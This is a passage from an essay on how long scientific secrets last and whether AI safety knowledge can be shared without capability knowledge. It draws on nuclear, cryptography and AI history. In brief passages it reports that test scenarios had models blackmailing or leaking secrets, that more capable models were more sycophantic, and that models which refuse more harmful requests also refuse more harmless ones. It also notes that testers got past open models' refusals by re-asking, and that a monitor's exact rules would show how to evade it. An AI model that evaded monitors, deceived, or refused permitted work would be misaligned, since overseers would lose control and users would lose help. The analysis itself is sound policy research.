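The United States funded both H5N1 projects, but an American board could not decide alone whether the results would be published. Its advice affected a Dutch hospital, laboratories in Asia and an agreement among the WHO's members, but the board did not represent any of them. The Dutch government then made its own decision under export law. If the two governments had disagreed, one could have allowed publication of work that the other wanted to restrict.

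The WHO meeting was international, but it did not clearly represent the public any better, since most attendees were flu researchers. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that "How safe is safe enough?" was a question of values for society, not for experts with a stake in the answer. The WHO could not have enforced a different conclusion either.

National governments have more influence over experiments than over papers because they fund many of the experiments. The US pause of 2014 and ban of 2026 both cover foreign laboratories that take US money, as Fouchier's did. But a private company paid for the horsepox synthesis, and a Canadian university carried it out. Although the 2026 policy lists the recreation of extinct microbes among its prohibited outcomes, it would not forbid a company from paying for the same work again.

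## How long secrecy lasts: nuclear physics, cryptography and AI

A laboratory can keep a result secret only until somebody else finds it, steals it or works it out from other clues. The delay may still be valuable if people use it to prepare. It has ranged from a few days to more than a decade, and the best-documented cases come from nuclear physics and cryptography.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

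In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw the danger at once. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

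In March 1939 Szilard and Enrico Fermi detected the neutrons at Columbia University. Fermi had answered an earlier appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted it. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had made the same discovery independently and published it in *Nature* within days. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible, so Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. This was an early form of managed access, and it protected the credit for being first, which David thought scientists publish to get. Two prominent British physicists agreed to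 support the plan.

Joliot refused because his team believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team also thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had seen the same neutrons in February. The laboratory had seen a different, harmless effect.

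On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. A single refusal had defeated the pact, an example of the unilateralist's curse. However, two teams had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, so even if the French had agreed, a pact without Germany and the Soviet Union might not have lasted long.

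### The embargo of 1940 and the graphite measurement

American physicists imposed secrecy on themselves a year later. The US government would not do it for them, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. In June the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. It passed sensitive papers to a small group of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them later with their original dates.

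Szilard had already persuaded colleagues to hold back several results. The most important concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs few enough for graphite to work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard.

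Later in 1940 German physicists made the same measurement and got more than twice Fermi's value, probably because impurities in their graphite were absorbing neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Two members of Joliot's team, who had escaped to England, made a similar mistake, but scientists there could check the result against Fermi's. Open publication helps scientists find their errors, and in this case the Americans gained by denying that help to Germany.

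Withholding the number probably delayed the German physicists, but it is unlikely to have decided whether Germany got a bomb. Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and he was right to be cautious. The historian Mark Walker later argued that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and judged it too expensive. Germany also never gave its project anything like the industrial resources that the United States gave the Manhattan Project.

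### What the missing papers revealed

The embargo hid the results, but readers could see that the papers had stopped. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading fission researchers in America and Britain were no longer publishing on the subject. From the journals alone, Flerov inferred that they were working on a weapon, and he wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so his letter was only one of the reasons the Soviet programme began. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap.

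Other Soviet agents supplied the details. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and earlier than American intelligence had thought likely. The US government had itself published an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. It described the methods used to produce the material for the bombs. Some of the scientists who had built the weapon argued that there was no secret to keep, because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature.

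In 1979, when five countries had already built hydrogen bombs, *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article on how the bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and had relied on published material, interviews and visits to factories. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the article. During the case, a researcher found weapons reports that officials had mistakenly left on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared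 in November.

The public did not learn the secret for more than 25 years, but the Soviet Union found it within a few. The lawsuit also revealed that officials thought Morland was close to the truth, which readers could not have learned from the article alone. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb.

### Unwritten skill

One reason may be that a description is not enough to make a weapon. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They concluded that designers depend on judgement acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. Documents and computer programs do not fully convey this judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore thought that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear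 weapons, people could eventually lose the ability to make them and would have to invent them again.

Part of their evidence is that later programmes were not much faster than the first. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, despite Fuchs's information, and Britain took more than five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every country also had to produce uranium or plutonium, which can take years even for people who know how.

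An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that the design of a nuclear bomb was easier to rediscover. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information. They took about two and a half years, and the laboratory's experts thought the design would have worked. The experiment did not include building the bomb.

Manufacturing can depend on skills that nobody knows they have. In the 2000s American weapons plants tried to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that they had last produced in 1989. They had the old records, but the new material was not right. After years they found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The earlier workers had not known this, so they could not have written it down.

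### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Mathematics needs no plutonium and little equipment, so it shows more clearly than nuclear physics how long an idea stays secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it.

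Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own, were the first to find the main ideas of public-key cryptography. James Ellis showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle but could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it, by his own account, in about half an hour. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone could read. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), and kept the work secret until December 1997, by which time academics had rediscovered all of it.

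| Method | Found in secret | Found in public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption with the product of two primes (RSA) | Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
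| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

Thinking of public-key cryptography was harder than finding a way to do it. After Diffie and Hellman published the idea in November 1976, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed only about five months to find the method that Cocks had found so quickly. GCHQ made little use of the discoveries, partly because the computers of the time were too slow, so secrecy gained the agency very little in this case.

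In the last case in the table, IBM was designing a cipher for the US government and strengthened it against an attack that outsiders didn't know about, which it kept secret at the NSA's request. The secret protected users of other ciphers only until someone else found the attack, but few people outside government studied ciphers in 1974, so it lasted much longer.

A secret tends to last less time when more groups are looking for it. Suppose that each outside group has a constant chance of finding the secret and would take ten years on average working alone. If two groups work independently, the average wait until one of them finds it is five years. With 20 groups it is six months. A hint that the answer exists, like the ones David described, shortens the wait further because more groups start looking.

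### Voluntary review and the directive of 1985

The NSA tried to slow the new public research. In 1977 one of its employees, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could suggest changes, which authors would be free to ignore. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret, though it later withdrew the order.

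Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which objected to few of them. But the arrangement relied on everyone's goodwill, and the field kept growing. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed such restrictions, and he posted it on the internet.

American officials also worried that the Soviet Union was learning from Western science. A National Academies panel reported in 1982 that open research had contributed very little to Soviet gains in technology, compared with other channels such as espionage and trade. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still the basis of American policy. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted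 as far as possible. If national security requires controls on federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify the work.

This rule protects researchers from vague pressure, because officials must either classify a result or leave it alone. It also left little room for intermediate restrictions, which is one reason American officials had no ready way to share the details of the H5N1 papers with selected scientists. The directive does not oblige companies to publish anything, and companies now do much of the most advanced AI research. China's draft export controls of October 2026 partly follow the same logic by exempting technology that is already public.

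### How far open models trail closed ones

In AI, people can measure the lag by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, from the newsletter scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Someone deciding whether to withhold a method needs the forward-looking lag, but that is a forecast, so nearly all published estimates are backward-looking.

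The newest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model on public sale had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when released, so the lag has not followed a clear trend.

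Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Open models have lagged further behind the frontier in cyberattack skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on 70 short tasks and on breaking into simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who got past occasional refusals by asking again. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are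 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
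| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures probably understate the lag, because models may have been trained on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, outsiders are three months further behind than the table suggests.

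The cost of equipment adds a further delay for people with little money. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can run it, because it takes up about 1.5 terabytes and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best closed models within a year. A government or large company may therefore be a few months behind, while a lone criminal with one computer is closer to a year behind, unless he rents access to a larger open model.

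In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that only ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests. But those tests measured more than cyberattacks, and Barry's later estimate of China's lag in cyberattacks is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

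### How methods spread between developers

Published papers are the simplest way for AI methods to spread, and the transformer spread this way. The leading companies now publish much less, but open-model developers such as DeepSeek still describe many of their methods. The leading companies read those papers too, so publication helps them as well as the developers trying to catch up.

Researchers also spread knowledge that their papers leave out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions gossip between researchers and moves between companies, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. A researcher who changes jobs takes the unwritten skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, including knowing which experiments failed. Secrecy agreements can forbid researchers to hand over documents, but they can hardly make them forget which approach worked.

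Rivals can also reconstruct a method after seeing what it achieves. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became available before outsiders knew much about how to train it, and within seven months a small academic team came close to reproducing it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one person had shown it was possible. OpenAI similarly began work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that Anthropic had solved a famous problem.

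Finally, a developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is often called distillation. This copies the stronger model's abilities without revealing the method behind them. About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

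Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On one set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A company can stop rivals from distilling its best model by not selling it, or by selling it only to selected customers. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview only to selected customers, though for other reasons.

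Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A company that learned a method on the day of a rival's release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. If so, the short lags in the table suggest that followers often learn or discover the main ideas before the leader's product appears. The need for unwritten skill seems to delay them less than it delayed bomb-makers, since AI researchers can run many experiments in the time it takes to build one factory. Someone who downloads finished weights needs even less skill.

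### Whether AI researchers shorten the lag

AI systems that do research increase both the number of groups looking for an answer and how fast each one works. In the earlier calculation, 20 groups took an average of six months to find a secret. If AI makes each group five times as fast, the average falls to about five weeks. The attack on HAWK is consistent with this, since a model and a human researcher reported similar results in the same week.

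AI can also recover secrets from small clues. The makers of open-source programs often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and the corrections show experts where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such corrections for Firefox. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Flerov needed expertise to interpret missing papers, but anyone with enough chips can run this model.

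AI may have the opposite effect on the race between developers. Companies with the most chips can run the most AI researchers, and they can use their strongest models for months before anyone else sees them. Epoch AI thought in April that this had made little difference so far but might widen the gap between developers within a few years. AI may therefore shorten the time that a secret lasts if one clever idea can reveal it, as with a flaw in a cipher, but lengthen it for a training method that others can only confirm with enormous experiments. The few companies with similar resources may still find the same method at about the same time, though.

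In late 2026 a small, carefully chosen group kept a cryptography result secret for only two weeks, which supports the first half of that prediction. Rumours of the lattice result behind November's false alarm reached the press ten days after Anthropic shared it with outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash hides a long document well, but a title is short enough to guess, and somebody had worked it out by the next morning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Before the paper was published that evening, three researchers who had read it described it anonymously to reporters for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to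 crack advanced encryption* (2026).

That result was harmless in practice, but on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had also separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same ones. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

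Defenders cannot act on such a secret without revealing part of it. On 2 December the NSA urged agencies to move to the newer standards faster, without naming the methods at risk. The next day, according to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone looking for the weakness could treat the announcement as a clue, much as Flerov did with the missing papers, although companies may also replace a method as a precaution.

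Theft is another risk. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's designs to the Soviet Union even though the project had army guards.

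Secrecy has to last long enough for people to replace the weak cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. If open models took seven months from the announcement to match the unreleased ones, somebody could use them to find the same weaknesses in July 2027. Hospitals and small companies will probably take longer to replace their cryptography than two of the best-funded AI companies. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA has warned that adversaries are already doing so. A new cipher won't protect the messages they have already stored, however long the companies keep the secret.

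## Can safety knowledge be shared without capability knowledge?

Temporary secrecy helps defenders only if someone tells them what to defend against. Many researchers would therefore share safety knowledge widely and guard capability knowledge, which is close to what Bostrom recommended and what Anthropic has said it does. This policy works only if people can tell the two apart, and Blomquist and colleagues doubt that they always can. They describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety measures need advanced capabilities and others help to produce them.

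### How a safety method became a product

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word on web pages, which is a poor way to learn to be helpful. A page that asks one question may go on to ask three more, so the model might answer a question with more questions. It also made things up and could be abusive. Safety researchers saw this as a mild case of misalignment, because the model had been trained to do something other than what users wanted. Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

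Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers.
2. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. From the rankings, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
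3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts with no person involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred the answers of a new version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the new one's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, the new model made up information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the original. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers, but it was no better on tests of bias.

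The training that produced these safety gains also made the model easier to sell. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were in effect judging how well the model served them. A competitor who read the paper learned how to make a small model more useful than one a hundred times its size.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and people began to argue about whether safety researchers had sped up the AI race they feared. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that more ambitious safety methods need the same machinery. He also thought that imitation alone worked nearly as well commercially, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work had brought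 powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was a chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. But he accepted that it might have raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

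All of these numbers are guesses. They combine the effects of the method and of OpenAI's decision to turn it into a free chatbot, so none of them measures the effect of publishing the method. If OpenAI had kept the method secret but still released the chatbot, most of the excitement would have followed, though competitors might have taken longer to respond.

### Do safety scores track capability?

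RLHF might be an unusual case. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to find out how often measured progress in safety is really progress in capability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so a single number could summarise most of the differences between models. To calculate it, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

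They then ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety test, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, two of the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
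|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, used in research on supervising strong AI | Answering questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −28% to −43% |
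| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons or mount cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". MT-Bench is the test in the table closest to what RLHF trains for, so these results would lead us to expect safety and usefulness to overlap in RLHF. The negative figures are more worrying, because they mean that more capable models flattered their users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

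The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error (zero for both) to a term that depends on accuracy, which here is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The second model scores worse only because it is less accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for the calibration error alone.

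These correlations show how safety scores change as models become more capable, but someone deciding whether to publish needs to know whether applying a safety finding would make a model more capable. A technique could raise a model's ETHICS score without improving anything else. But where a test tracks capability, outsiders can't tell from the score alone whether a technique did that or made the model more capable overall. Ren and colleagues also found that arguments about which areas were "really" safety predicted the correlations badly, so a laboratory that sorts its findings by intuition will probably make the same mistakes.

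### Later work on the same question

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found a similar split. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was strongly negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests measured something separate. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

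Their most practical finding is that models' rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of bias, matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

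Tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, give more mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four such tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges which were unsafe. Overall accuracy rose with the models' general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect), but the ability to recognise harmless records hardly did (0.16). A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the test's main measure. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models behaved worse.

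*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) offers a reason for results like this. Safety tests measure the potential for harm, so GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. But there is evidence that some safety work can be separated from capability work. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict.

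### Interpretability and the argument over publishing it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's researchers have found more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, and they can strengthen or weaken these features. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

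Both competitors and attackers can use interpretability research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that need to explain their decisions, and urged competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in it themselves. An attacker who has a model's weights could use interpretability to edit the model and weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

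Interpretability researchers have debated whether to publish their work. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) knew of no attempt to make a network easier to understand that had also made it more capable. But two papers on improving capabilities had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a main motivation, which the researchers confirmed. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Hobbhahn and Chan expected the problem to grow, because tools good enough to help with safety will probably help with capability too.

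One proposal was to show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. Its proponents thought basic insights into how networks operate carried the most risk, since these could lead to new designs. They saw less risk in methods that only detect something in a model, and very little in further examples of a known mechanism.

The researchers they consulted disagreed about how openly to share interpretability research. Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with the outside world, which fits the secrecy he had introduced at MIRI. Another contributor thought that really understanding models would mean being able to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood them that well could also greatly improve them. He wanted researchers to agree on vetting and confidentiality before they needed them.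 Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse a field that was still bad at interpreting models and needed many more people. He would ask only whether a result directly helps someone improve capabilities without adding to understanding. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods make a network easier to interpret but somewhat reduce its performance, which makes those methods especially good to publish.

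A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post praised Anthropic's papers on the inner workings of transformers but thought publishing them had done harm, partly because they inspired Hyena, an alternative to the transformer. The commenter preferred invitation-only workshops, which would limit the harm but keep out unexpected newcomers.

There is little evidence of harm so far. Nearly all large language models still use the transformer, and the same reader admitted that not much had happened yet in either direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models, but it counts informal analysis as interpretability. Developers do a lot of informal analysis themselves, so they would probably have found some of these improvements even if safety researchers had published nothing.

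### Tests, monitors and incident reports

Learning how to test a model for dangerous skills does not give a competitor a stronger model. The exception is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. Testers need it to avoid underestimating the danger, but the same techniques improve a model's ordinary work. This may be why Blomquist and colleagues list evaluation frameworks both as safety work that can be separated from capability and, when the evaluation needs sophisticated AI reasoning, as safety work that can't.

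Test results can also help attackers. AISI's comparison of open models on cyberattacks could help a criminal choose which one to download, though the added risk is small because public rankings of coding ability already provide much the same information. Publishing tests for deception can spoil them, as it does other tests, and a model trained to pass them may still deceive in ways nobody thought to test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend holding some of these tests back.

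Monitoring software watches what a model or its users do and raises an alarm. It doesn't make models more capable, so competitors learn little of value from it, and Blomquist and colleagues count it as separable from capability knowledge. But attackers can learn what it misses, as with the detector for fake news written by Grover. A developer can publish the general design while keeping the exact rules and thresholds private, as a bank might describe its fraud checks without giving the amount that triggers them.

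Warnings that a new design weakens monitoring, like those from the researchers OpenAI dismissed, are harder to share because, as with the mousepox research, the warning itself contains the sensitive information.

Incident reports rarely spread capability knowledge, because a developer can withhold the steps needed to repeat a failure until it has fixed the fault. Some reports do reveal that a method works. When Anthropic accused competitors of training on Claude's answers, it alerted other companies to watch for customers who ask millions of questions, but it also suggested to everyone that the practice was worth the effort.

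| Safety finding | What a competitor learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes models follow instructions | How to build a more useful product | Little |
| A basic insight into how networks work | Possibly a better design | With open weights, possibly how to remove safeguards |
| A procedure for testing dangerous skills | Little, apart from elicitation tricks | Little |
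| The questions in such a test | Little, unless it trains on them | Sometimes dangerous facts |
| The results of such a test | That a skill is within reach | Which model to use |
| The general design of a monitor | Little | That somebody is watching |
| A monitor's exact rules | Little | How to avoid setting it off |
| A warning that a new design defeats monitoring | The design | Where oversight is weak |
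| An incident report without the steps | Which mistake to avoid | That a weakness existed |

Most of the knowledge listed in the table has a part that the holder can publish and a part worth withholding. Training methods, basic insights and warnings about particular designs are the hard cases, because the useful part is also the sensitive part.

### When a gain in capability is worth accepting

Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed up progress, so their accidental contribution to it should be small. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most advances in capability have come from broad ideas and trial and error, with little help from detailed understanding. This is a good argument about the average finding, but it is weaker for publication decisions, because a few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities,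 and RLHF was likely one of them. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a sixth publication may be harmful even if the first five were not.

A finding that clearly improves capability may still be worth sharing if it improves safety more. Suppose a model makes two serious mistakes per million tasks, and a new method halves that rate. If the method also makes the model so useful that people give it 1.5 million tasks instead of one million, the number of serious mistakes still falls, from 2 to 1.5. If they give it three million, the number rises to 3. The number stays the same if use doubles, though this calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra tasks.

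A capabilities score leaves out risks that grow with what a model knows. Christiano thought RLHF made models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. If he was right, RLHF is less risky than a method that teaches a model more about viruses, even if both raise the model's score. He also thought that withholding methods like RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden change. That is possible, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

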